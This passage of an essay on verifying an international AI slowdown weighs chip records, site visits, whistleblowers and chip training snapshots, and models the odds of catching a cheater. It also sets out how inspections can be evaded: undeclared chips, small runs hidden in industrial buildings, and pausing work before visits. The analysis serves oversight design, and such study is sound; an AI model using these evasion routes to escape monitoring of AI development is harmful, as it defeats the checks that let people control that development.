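| Records kept by the chips | Large training runs on declared chips | Work on undeclared chips, and research that needs only small experiments |
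| Visits to data centres | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Secret sites, and work that staff stop before a visit |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Secret projects of any size | Projects with a small and loyal staff |

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed the third and least familiar check, in which AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would compare the snapshots from a sample of chips with the developer's training records. If a secret run used 2% of a site's chips, inspectors who checked 100 chips at random would have an 87% chance of finding at least one chip from that run.

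Better training methods make this kind of inspection harder. Kaplan disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. With chips that each do 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a country could complete a run half that size in six months with about 8,000 chips. At 2 kilowatts each, the chips would need only 16 megawatts, and a government could easily hide them in an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors may also struggle to recognise reinforcement learning, because a model in that stage of training spends much of its time producing text, as it does when it serves customers.

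Iraq's nuclear programme shows the risk of relying on declared sites. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same complex. The agency learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

### How good the checks have to be

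Sceptics conclude from such cases that a determined government or company can always hide something. Supporters of verification reply that it doesn't have to find everything. The American arms negotiator Paul Nitze called verification effective if it would detect a militarily significant violation in time for the United States to respond. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies the same idea. It aims to detect the loss of weapons-grade uranium within about a month, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium, which takes much longer to turn into a bomb.

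For an AI slowdown, the time available depends on the lead:

months before a cheater draws level = lead ÷ (cheater's speed − leader's speed)

The next table assumes that the leader has slowed to half its normal speed and that the checks have the same chance of catching the cheater each month.

| Lead | Cheater's speed | Time before it draws level | Caught in time at 20% a month | Caught in time at 50% a month |
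|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Normal | 6 months | 74% | 98% |
| 3 months | Double | 2 months | 36% | 75% |
| 6 months | Normal | 12 months | 93% | more than 99% |
| 6 months | Double | 4 months | 59% | 94% |

Rather weak checks can thus protect a leader against a cheater that works at normal speed. They work much less well if the cheater's AI starts to speed up its research, so recursive self-improvement threatens verification as well as the lead. The figures also slightly overstate the protection, because the leader needs time to get back to full speed after it catches the cheater. If two companies are almost level, either could fall behind before the checks found anything.

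Checks can also expose secrets. An evaluator that works with several companies is an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and had tried to reach its internal data in May, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. If a thief did obtain a leader's training methods from an evaluator, a check meant to protect the leader's lead would have reduced it.

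Inspectors can reduce this danger by collecting less. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They could measure and X-ray what came out to check that it was not a banned missile, but they had no right to tour the factory. AI evaluators can similarly work on a company's own computers and take away only the answer to an agreed question.

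False alarms are harder to avoid. If a monthly check wrongly suggests cheating 5% of the time, an honest company has a 46% chance of being wrongly suspected at least once in a year. A rival that resumed racing at the first alarm would probably not slow down for long. The parties would therefore need a quick way to settle suspicions, such as an inspection at a few days' notice, before either gave up on the agreement.
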